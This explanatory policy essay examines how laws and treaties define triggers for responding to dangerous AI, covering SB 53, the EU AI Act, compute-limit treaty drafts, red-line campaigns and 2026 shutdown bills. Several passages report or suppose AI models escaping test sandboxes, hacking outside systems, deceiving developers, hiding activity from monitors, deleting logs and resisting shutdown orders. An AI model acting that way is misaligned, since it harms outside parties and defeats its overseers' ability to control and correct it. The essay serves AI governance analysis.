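# Legal and policy triggers for responding to dangerous AI capabilities and incidents

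## What a trigger is and why one definition cannot serve every response

A trigger is a condition in a law, treaty or policy that, when met, gives someone a duty or power to respond. Disease-control treaties and banking laws have contained triggers for decades. More recently, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have written them for artificial intelligence, mostly so that officials hear about serious accidents involving the most capable models. Lawmakers still disagree about how to word triggers and how high to set them.

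*OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported in July that AI systems under test at OpenAI had broken out of their testing environment and hacked into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California's SB 53 already required developers of the most capable models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state, but everything the state knew about this event came from what the companies had chosen to publish. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's emergency office, told legislators that the event "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

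The threshold was probably too high for requiring a report, but the same threshold might be about right, or even too low, for ordering a model shut down.

### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts: a condition, the evidence needed to treat it as met, a decision-maker who judges whether it has been met, a consequence, a deadline for that consequence, and a rule for how the response ends. The evidence needed may be a suspicion, a test result or the finding of a full investigation.

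In SB 53, for example, the triggering condition is a critical safety incident, which the statute defines through four categories. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of them require actual harm. The developer makes the initial judgment about whether an event qualifies. It must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering a qualifying event but need not disclose it publicly, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The notice need contain little more than a date and a brief summary, and filing it ends the developer's duty.

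The one category that does not require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena object that nobody can establish deception or increased risk without first gathering the facts, which is the purpose of a report. A company that reads the condition strictly can therefore choose not to report because it lacks information that only an inquiry would uncover.

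Terms for ending a response matter far more when the response is a restriction. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI judged the evidence, chose the restriction and set the terms for lifting it. If it had set no terms, the length of the pause would have been open to bargaining from the start.

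Triggers differ in how much freedom they leave the decision-maker. Under an automatic trigger, the consequence follows without any further decision once the condition is met, while a discretionary trigger lets a named authority decide whether to act. Someone must establish the facts in both cases, so an automatic trigger removes only the choice of response.

Some duties need no trigger, so nobody has to argue about whether something has gone wrong. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

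### Capabilities, incidents and what follows from them

Triggers for AI are mainly of two kinds. A capability trigger concerns what a model could do, such as break into well-defended networks, and the evidence for it comes largely from tests. An incident trigger concerns something that has happened, and the evidence comes from logs, victims and investigators. Capability triggers are by nature pre-harm triggers, because a developer can meet one before anyone is injured or anything is damaged. An incident trigger can also be pre-harm, as when a model escapes its test environment but damages nothing.

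Triggers also differ in their consequences. A reporting trigger requires only that someone be told, while an intervention trigger brings a restriction, such as a pause, a shutdown or sanctions.

Either a capability or an incident can trigger either a report or a pause in work. SB 53 requires a report after an incident, while OpenAI held back work on Astra in response to a capability. A representative of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the August hearing that the company stopped its testing at once after a review of 141,000 test logs turned up three incidents of models getting into the systems of real organizations. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring developers to report capabilities too, by disclosing unexpected signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking.

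People often argue about "the threshold" for AI without saying which of these combinations they mean. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a pause mechanism. A pause mechanism would need an intervention trigger. Lowering the threshold in SB 53 would not create one, because a critical safety incident under that law leads only to a report.

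### Rules and standards

Legal theory already describes this choice of wording as one between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their content is set. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while courts or agencies decide what a standard requires afterwards.

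A rule takes more work to write because someone has to decide in advance which speeds are dangerous on which roads. A standard takes more work to apply because every driver has to guess what a judge would think reasonable, and the judge then has to work it out again for each case. So a rule is worth writing when the same question will come up thousands of times, and a standard is better when the event is so rare and varied that most of the work of drafting a rule would be wasted. Kaplow also distinguished when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. The complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct is often about simple rules, and a legislature can write a complicated one.

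The definition of a critical safety incident contains both a rule and a standard. The rule covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and a company's lawyers can apply it by counting. The standard is "materially increased catastrophic risk," and two competent lawyers could disagree about whether the same hack meets it. A disagreement over whether an event falls under the legal category that starts the response is called a classification dispute. A compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is one of the purest rules in AI law.

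By Kaplow's reasoning, rules would suit reports, which will be numerous and similar, while standards would suit shutdowns, which will be rare and unlike one another. But the urgency of a shutdown favors a rule, because a standard would have to be interpreted during the emergency. A week spent deciding what "material" means could then do more harm than years spent drafting a rule in advance.

The size of the companies is another reason to favour rules. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models a regulator that learns what compliance costs by watching what firms do. Firms that are large relative to their market then adjust their conduct to influence the standard the regulator will set. Rules avoid this problem. The concern applies fairly well to AI, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models. But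 a rule is protected from such influence only once it becomes law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments to SB 53 while it was still a bill narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm.

### The cost of false and missed alarms

Medicine has a formula for deciding when to act on an uncertain diagnosis. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For example, malaria kills quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting toxic chemotherapy (*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*).

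Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real. Acting on a real danger gains *B*, compared with doing nothing. Acting on a false alarm costs *C*. The expected gain from acting is then *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and this is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same result in the form 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). *B* is the benefit of treating a patient who is ill, minus any harm the treatment does to that patient, and *H* is the net harm of treating a patient who is not ill.

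Suppose that acting on a real danger from an AI model gains $1 billion. The dollar figures here are only illustrations.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Act when the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A report to the authorities | $10,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| An outside inspection | $1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| A shutdown | $100 million | about 1 in 11, or 9% |

The threshold for the shutdown is about 9,000 times the threshold for the report, so no single definition can serve both. If the threshold for both is 9%, officials won't hear about an event with a 2% chance of being a real danger. The developer saves $10,000, while the public carries an expected loss of $20 million. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, companies will shut down models on almost no evidence. At that probability, there would be 99,999 false alarms for every real danger, and at $100 million each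 they would cost about $10 trillion for a gain of $1 billion.

The conditions for requiring a report should therefore differ from those for requiring a shutdown, even when both concern the same model and the same kind of danger. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar conclusion by considering how to draft the laws. They would apply light reporting duties to a wide class of events and keep the narrow categories in today's laws for more onerous disclosures.

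The figure for reports is a little too favorable, because a report prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. If only one report in a hundred about a real danger led anyone to prevent the loss, *B* would shrink to $10 million and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 1,000, which is still about 90 times lower than the threshold for a shutdown. *C* should also include the time officials spend reading reports and the serious cases they overlook because of trivial ones. The emergency office's statement to Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable" is best read as expressing this concern. The concern is valid and justifies a somewhat higher threshold for reports, but not one that waits for 50 casualties.

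The formula also leaves things out, and some of them are large.

It is reasonable to assume that good decisions elsewhere can offset a billion-dollar loss, but not a loss that nobody can undo. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that prevention is worth more when harm is hard to reverse, and that it may be essential when harm arrives too fast for a later remedy. The paper also warns that prevention requires lawmakers to predict the harm and may lead them to restrict too much. A temporary pause has the advantage that a company can restart the model afterward, though it cannot recover the lost time.

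The probability *p* is also hard to estimate for AI. A doctor deciding about malaria has case counts and trials, but nobody has a comparable record for catastrophes caused by AI. A threshold of 9% is little use to an official who cannot tell whether *p* is 1% or 20%. A California Assembly committee analysis quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning that measures taken early on limited evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make mitigation impossible.

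Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that the formula also assumes that the probability of the disease and the outcomes of treatment are independent, and that it fails when doctors define the disease by the very outcome they hope to prevent. A law that defines an incident by its death toll has a similar defect. By the time an event meets the definition, *p* is 1, but the deaths have already happened and no response can prevent them.

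Finally, *B* and *C* fall on different people, since the company pays for a shutdown and the public gets most of the benefit. A company that valued the public's $1 billion benefit at a tenth of that amount would count *B* as $100 million, and would not shut anything down until the danger was 50% likely. Who makes the decision can therefore change the threshold as much as the wording does.

### Where the time goes

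A response can be slow even when the threshold is well set. The total delay does not show the cause, so it helps to divide it into four stages. Detection is the time taken to notice the event or capability. Classification is the time taken to settle whether it fits the legal category. Decision is the time an authority takes to choose a response, and an automatic trigger removes this stage. Execution is the time taken to carry out the response.

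Public health agencies already time their work in this way. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) examined 41 outbreaks and similar events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The target was to detect an event within 7 days, notify the authorities within 1 more day, and complete the early response within another 7 days. Countries met the detection target in 54% of events, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%, but they met all three in only 27%. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease, while responses were most often delayed by a lack of resources.

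The countries picked these events themselves, so the percentages are weak evidence about outbreaks in general. The method applies more widely. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covered 1,435 events in Thailand in 2024 and 2025. Notification was the weakest stage there, at 73%, compared with 85% for detection and 83% for response, although it had been the strongest in the five-country study.

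The outbreak scheme has no separate interval for deciding whether an event legally counts. AI law needs one because its categories are new and contested. A reporting deadline may not help here. SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of a critical safety incident, so it does not limit how long detection takes, and it never starts if the developer concludes that the event was not such an incident. The Hugging Face case had both kinds of delay. The agents had probed the site as early as May, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses Two Months Before* (2026), and the state took legal action only in November, when the attorney general filed the lawsuit reported in LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

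People take four main positions on how to write triggers for AI. Some want fixed thresholds with automatic consequences, because officials under pressure hesitate. Others would leave the decision to a named authority, because nobody can write a condition in advance that fits events nobody has seen. A third group wants triggers that apply before harm occurs, and argues that a law that applies only after casualties misses the best chance to prevent them. A fourth group thinks disputes over how to classify an event cause the delay, and would rather settle who classifies it, and what rules apply in the meantime, than adjust the threshold.

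## The case for fixed thresholds that take effect by themselves

A company that has just trained a dangerous model has already spent the money, and its rivals are probably close behind, so its managers have a strong incentive to believe the model is safe enough to keep. A government that wants the tax revenue or the military advantage may readily agree. Supporters of fixed thresholds want to settle what counts as too dangerous years in advance, when nobody knows whose model will cross the threshold first and a long debate does little harm. Once the threshold is law, crossing it starts the response automatically, so the response doesn't depend on anyone being willing to act during an emergency.

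Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out a well-known version of the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. A developer promises in advance to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delay its work if they are not ready. One of his examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who disagree about whether such a model is two years or twenty years away can still agree on what to do when it arrives, and if it never does, the developer will have given up very little by making the promise.

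Companies wrote policies of this kind for themselves, and critics soon asked who would enforce them. In *Taking control*, first prepared for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) objected that companies could decide how much risk was acceptable and drop their promises if they thought a competitor was being reckless. He also objected that auditors had to show that a model was dangerous, whereas in other high-risk industries the company has to show that its product is safe. He wanted a legal limit instead.

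A dispute in August 2026 supports part of his complaint. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and Anthropic announced no pause. Anthropic's policy commits it to matching a competitor's efforts to reduce risk from highly capable models. In *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, Charbel-Raphael accused Anthropic of defecting but accepted that the policy did not require a pause. Others in the discussion suspected that OpenAI had given up nothing by pausing. Because there was no agreed threshold for pausing and no agreed definition of "pause", outsiders could not tell whether either company had kept its word.

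### What a compute threshold does without a decision

A compute threshold is the easiest kind to apply. A developer has to reserve chips before it starts training, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take, and a law can forbid the run before the model exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that this timing is crucial, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. Rival states can also check a limit on compute much more easily than each other's judgments about what is dangerous, because the largest runs need thousands of expensive, specialized chips.

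The compute thresholds already in force do far less than this. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training). Crossing this threshold obliges the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce any risks found, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

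The developer can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models above it. Restricting a model or taking it off the market requires a separate decision.

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, including later fine-tuning. Every developer above the threshold must report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a safety framework and send the state their summaries of catastrophic risk. These duties apply without an official having to designate the developer. But the developer still judges whether an incident has occurred, and crossing the threshold does not stop a model from being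 trained or released.

Neither law, then, tests the claim that an automatic threshold can halt dangerous development. The proposals that would do so are still drafts.

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would not. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts similar limits into treaty language. Its annotations describe the numbers as best guesses.

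That treaty automatically bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training above 10²³ FLOP on an existing model. A state that discovers a larger run must halt it, and it can resume only if a new international agency approves. The treaty also presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove intent.

Other steps need a decision. The agency may order a pause in a smaller run if monitoring turns up worrying abilities. Exemptions, such as those for medical technology or self-driving vehicles, need a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council.

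Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are approved automatically if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, though it can give notice that it needs longer. If the agency is too short-staffed to answer anyone, these medium-sized runs go ahead, while the largest runs remain illegal.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had proposed the same 10²⁴ limit two years earlier, with regulation starting at 10²¹. His draft also bans human-level AI and other "highly dangerous" systems, regardless of how much compute they used. This ban is a standard, so someone would have to decide when a model met it.

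Even a numerical threshold can be disputed. Miotti defined FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a company that trained in a lower-precision format could argue that its operations did not count. The later treaty closes this gap by using either the total operations in whatever format the developer used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

A compute threshold can also trigger an inquiry, after which people decide whether to impose restrictions. The Existential Risk Observatory, a research group, proposes a treaty that would require audits once a compute threshold is crossed. A network of government AI safety institutes would then decide whether the risks justified a pause.

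The thresholds in the laws and the drafts look backwards when compared. California requires incident reports only from developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP, while the drafts would ban training at a hundredth of that scale. A ban should need stronger evidence of danger than a report does, and each draft taken alone follows that order by setting its threshold for monitoring below its threshold for prohibition.

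People disagree about fixed thresholds mainly because they disagree about how large the possible loss is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and they would accept many false alarms to prevent it. They concede that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and see this as a reason to set the limit low.

The limit would have blocked the training of some models that turned out not to be catastrophic, though the drafts would let people keep using existing models. By their figures, training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B. The companies released both models in 2025, and no catastrophe followed. This is decent evidence that 10²⁴ was a cautious limit for 2025, but weaker evidence about later years, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same compute.

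### A ban that lists dangerous traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act tries to name the dangerous abilities directly. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a UK bill had the same aim.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

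The bill also bans systems that might lead to superintelligence. It lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and a system with any one of them would be illegal. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

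Both bans would apply without any agency first designating a system. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its final approval before releasing a model to the public. This default is the opposite of the treaty's 30-day rule, because the pause would continue indefinitely if Congress never funded the department.

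Somebody still has to decide whether a model has one of the traits. Almost any chatbot can deceive a person in some setting, so they would have to decide how often and how well a model must do so before it has the "capacity" to deceive. Developers would need to know, since the penalties include up to 20 years in prison and, as Reason points out, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

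The same article's more damaging point is that the bill would make the leading models illegal on the day it took effect, if its sponsors are right about what those models can do. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI.

Every leading model has already crossed the bill's threshold, so the threshold cannot separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The sponsors might reply that they want to stop the leading companies anyway, but prosecutors would still have to make that separation by choosing whom to charge, and the bill would then depend on official discretion. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Its drafters would first have to define the term, because the larger bill uses it once without defining it.

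### How a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold avoids most of these arguments about wording because it measures compute, which is a proxy for ability. The relation between the two changes as researchers find better training methods and data.

Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes *C* FLOP today will take *C*/3ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. Suppose a dangerous ability now takes slightly more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

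| Years from now | FLOP needed for the same ability | Thresholds that still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | California, EU, draft ban |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | EU, draft ban |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | EU, draft ban |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Draft ban |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Draft ban |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | None (monitoring only) |

California's threshold stops covering the ability almost immediately, the EU's after about 25 months, and the draft ban's after a little over four years. The ability is just as dangerous in the last row as in the first, and by then many more organizations can afford it.

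The threefold rate may be too slow for 2026, since it comes from models released up to 2023. Reason reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Some of this gain in ability may come from using more compute, so it does not translate directly into training efficiency. But if efficiency were also improving twice as fast, the compute needed for a given ability would fall ninefold each year, and the compute needed for the ability in the table would drop below the EU threshold in about 13 months.

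Progress is also uneven. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A regulator could plan for a steady threefold decline, but would probably get little warning of another advance of that size.

A fixed threshold can also become too strict. Companies keep training larger models, so a threshold that once covered only the few most capable ones gradually covers ordinary products. A law meant to cover only the leading developers has to raise its threshold over time, while a law meant to keep a particular ability from becoming available has to lower it. Legislators need to know which kind of law they are writing before they can judge whether its threshold is out of date.

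### Moving the threshold, and what that costs

Supporters of compute thresholds know that the thresholds become outdated, and most proposals include a way to change the number. Miotti proposed that governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold, which he expected to fall. At the threefold rate, a limit that was right at one meeting would be three times too high by the next. If governments failed to agree at two meetings in a row, it would be nine times too high.

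The treaty from If Anyone Builds It allows much faster changes to the thresholds. The agency's director-general can change them immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, by majority vote if necessary.

American proposals leave more of the power to change thresholds with legislators. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, sets an initial threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills. In California, a state department will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature would have to enact them. The European Commission can amend its own threshold, and in the meantime it can designate an unusually efficient model individually.

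Letting officials act faster makes the rules less certain. A company might spend months preparing a training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the treaty's limit, and find that the director-general had lowered the limit the week before. An official who can change the limit at will can stop almost any particular run, so companies would lobby that official, and governments might suspect that a change was aimed at their own laboratories. Designation has the same drawback on a smaller scale, since the developer can dispute the Commission's judgment about its model.

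A treaty could instead schedule the reductions ahead of time, dividing the threshold by three every January unless the parties voted otherwise. This fits the case for binding in advance better than an annual review does, because developers would know the limit years ahead and the threshold would keep falling even if the parties deadlocked. But the drafters would have to guess the rate, and sudden progress could still outpace the schedule.

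No schedule can work forever. Scher and colleagues warn that if efficiency keeps improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those computers. They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, since the compute limit holds only if governments control the progress that weakens it. Officials can't measure the danger of research in FLOP, so they would have to judge which projects bring superintelligence closer, and the proposal would come to depend on those judgments as well as on a simple number.

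### Red lines without a number

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the most prominent campaign for binding commitments made in advance, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people and 50 organizations signed it at its launch in September 2025, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters of the campaign. The call names dangers such as engineered pandemics and the loss of human control, but it does not specify the red lines or set a numerical threshold.

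Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained there that "none of these lines seem very red to me". His main example was a demand by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that AI never lower the barriers to acquiring prohibited weapons. Habryka argued that AI has already crossed that line, because current systems give people slightly more help with biological weapons than they had before, and he asked whether Guterres wanted to ban all AI development immediately. The campaign's own examples, such as bans on mass surveillance and on AI systems that pass themselves off as human, sounded to him like ordinary targets for regulation.

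Charbel-Raphael, one of the campaign's organizers, replied that the Guterres line was not theirs and that they had left the call broad on purpose. He said that including a specific red line would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project". The organizers were unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He expected negotiations to settle the exact terms.

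The supporters' article describes how negotiators might find such thresholds. They would first agree on which behavior is clearly acceptable and which is clearly not, then use case studies to narrow the gray area. "Power-seeking" is hard to define this way because a program that requests more computing time may only need it for its assigned task. Self-copying without human approval is easier to define because it is an identifiable act.

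A threshold can be useful even if it is arbitrary. A comment on the LessWrong post *Smokey, This Is Not Nam* objects that AI improves through many small steps and at different rates in different skills, so there is no obvious point at which to draw the line. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal for reactors is less than one chance in 10,000 per year of core damage, as the Existential Risk Observatory notes, and engineers know what they have to show even though nothing special happens at that number.

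AI developers might not be able to show anything comparable. The supporters' article would require them to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a red line, and it concedes that for many current language models they probably cannot. A precise red line with that burden of proof could therefore amount to a ban on many existing models. The article accepts this and says that developers who cannot provide the proof should return to the design stage. Some people who signed a general call for red lines may not have expected such a ban.

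Habryka has the better argument about triggers. The advantage of binding in advance is that people decide where the line is before they need it, and the signatories agreed only that there should be one. Charbel-Raphael may well be right that a more specific text would have attracted far fewer signatories. He has since moved closer to Habryka's position, writing in 2026 that it was time to set out more clearly both the red lines and the conditions for lifting a pause.

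By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement that the campaign asked for, though they had discussed it more than before. According to Charbel-Raphael, almost all members favored some form of regulation or red lines at a UN Security Council debate soon after the launch. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI at that debate. The Council later took up loss of control over AI as a matter of international peace and security, at France's initiative. President Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he still opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology, Roll Call reported. An agreement without the United States would leave out most of the companies that train the most capable models.

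## The case for leaving the decision to an authority

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* left out specific lines, partly because its organizers were unsure how to word them. People who favor discretionary triggers expect that difficulty to last. California's legislators wrote SB 53 in 2025 with models that escape their developers' control in mind, yet within a year the state's emergency office concluded that the Hugging Face hack fell outside the law's wording. Drafters will probably do worse with a danger nobody has imagined yet.

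A company can also stop just short of a fixed threshold. A training run of 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls outside SB 53 entirely, although the resulting model would be practically the same as one trained with 2% more compute. An official who could judge each model on its merits would have no reason to treat the two differently, so the company would gain nothing by trimming the run. Supporters of this position would therefore describe the danger in general terms and trust a named authority to recognize it.

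### Article 39 and the veto

The best-known trigger of this kind is in the UN Charter. Article 39 requires the Security Council to determine whether there is a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression", terms the Charter does not define. If the Council finds one, it may impose sanctions or authorize force.

The drafters of the UN Charter deliberately left these terms undefined. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Bolivia and the Philippines proposed lists of acts that would count as aggression, and Bolivia wanted the Security Council's response to a listed act to be automatic. The committee on enforcement rejected the proposals because methods of war were changing too fast for any list to be complete, the Council would take unlisted acts less seriously, and an aggressor could exploit the gaps. It also feared that an automatic response would lead to sanctions or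 the use of troops too early.

The committee was right that any list would be incomplete. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, and no list of hostile acts drawn up in 1945 would have included a virus. Leaving the terms undefined need not slow the response either. The Council found a breach of the peace on the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and imposed sanctions four days later.

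But any of the five permanent members can block a decision by voting against it. During the Cold War the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on only two governments, Southern Rhodesia's and South Africa's. It could respond to the invasion of South Korea in 1950 because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings. In February 2022, 11 of the 15 members voted for a resolution against Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it.

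A clearer definition of aggression would not have changed that vote. An automatic response would have bypassed the veto, but the permanent members would probably never have signed a Charter that could send troops against them without their consent. In 1974 the General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression that listed acts, but it let the Council add to the list or decide that a listed act was not aggression.

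The UN Security Council could use Article 39 against dangerous AI development without amending the UN Charter, and it has already discussed loss of control over AI as a matter of peace and security. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and each country has a veto it could use to block action against its own developers. National laws can avoid this problem by giving the decision to a single official, but then the decision depends heavily on what that official wants.

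### The emergency powers proposed in 2026

Most of the American proposals followed the Hugging Face hack. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut the models down. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the same week, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce.

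These are the only two of the American proposals with public bill text. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later there was still no text, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relied on a Reuters report whose sources included two Senate aides.

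Anthropic's draft is confidential. Three people described its terms to Politico, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarized Politico's report in October. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's proposal, a set of recommendations to the legislature, on 18 November. The SAFE AI Act was only an outline when its three sponsors presented it on 19 November, as the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) reports.

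The EU's AI Act, the only one of these that is already law, is in the last row for comparison.

| Proposal | Condition | Who decides | What the order can do | Review | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (July, bill text) | A "covered incident" has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Any proportionate step, up to shutdown | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | None |
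| FRONTIER Act (July, bill text) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Agency hearing, then a federal district court | 45 days, then 90 days at a time |
| Senate draft (September, press reports) | Government judges the model unsafe | Federal government, agency not reported | Block release | Federal court | Not reported |
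| Anthropic's draft (October, press reports) | "Foreseeable, imminent risk" of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspend release or use | The judge rules before the order takes effect | Not reported |
| California (18 November, governor's announcement) | An emergency | The state | Immediate shutdown | Not announced | Not announced |
| SAFE AI Act (19 November, sponsors' press release) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government, agency not announced | Stop the model | "Due process", no details announced | Not announced |
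| EU AI Act (in force) | Where "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | EU courts | None |

The two House bills differ mainly in whether they address past events or future risks. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one way, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident "has occurred". It is also much broader, because most of the listed incidents need not harm anyone. These include a model interfering with a lawful order to shut it down, hiding its activity from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend.

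Suppose tests show that a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, but nobody has used it that way. Commerce could probably act under the FRONTIER Act, while Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. If a customer-service model deletes its own logs to avoid detection, with no prospect of mass casualties, only Homeland Security could act.

The kill switch bill might also not have covered the Hugging Face hack. It excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", and Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that the hack "occurred during an internal evaluation". The Secretary could argue that it was no longer a test once the model broke into another company's computers, and would probably win, but would have to argue this during an emergency.

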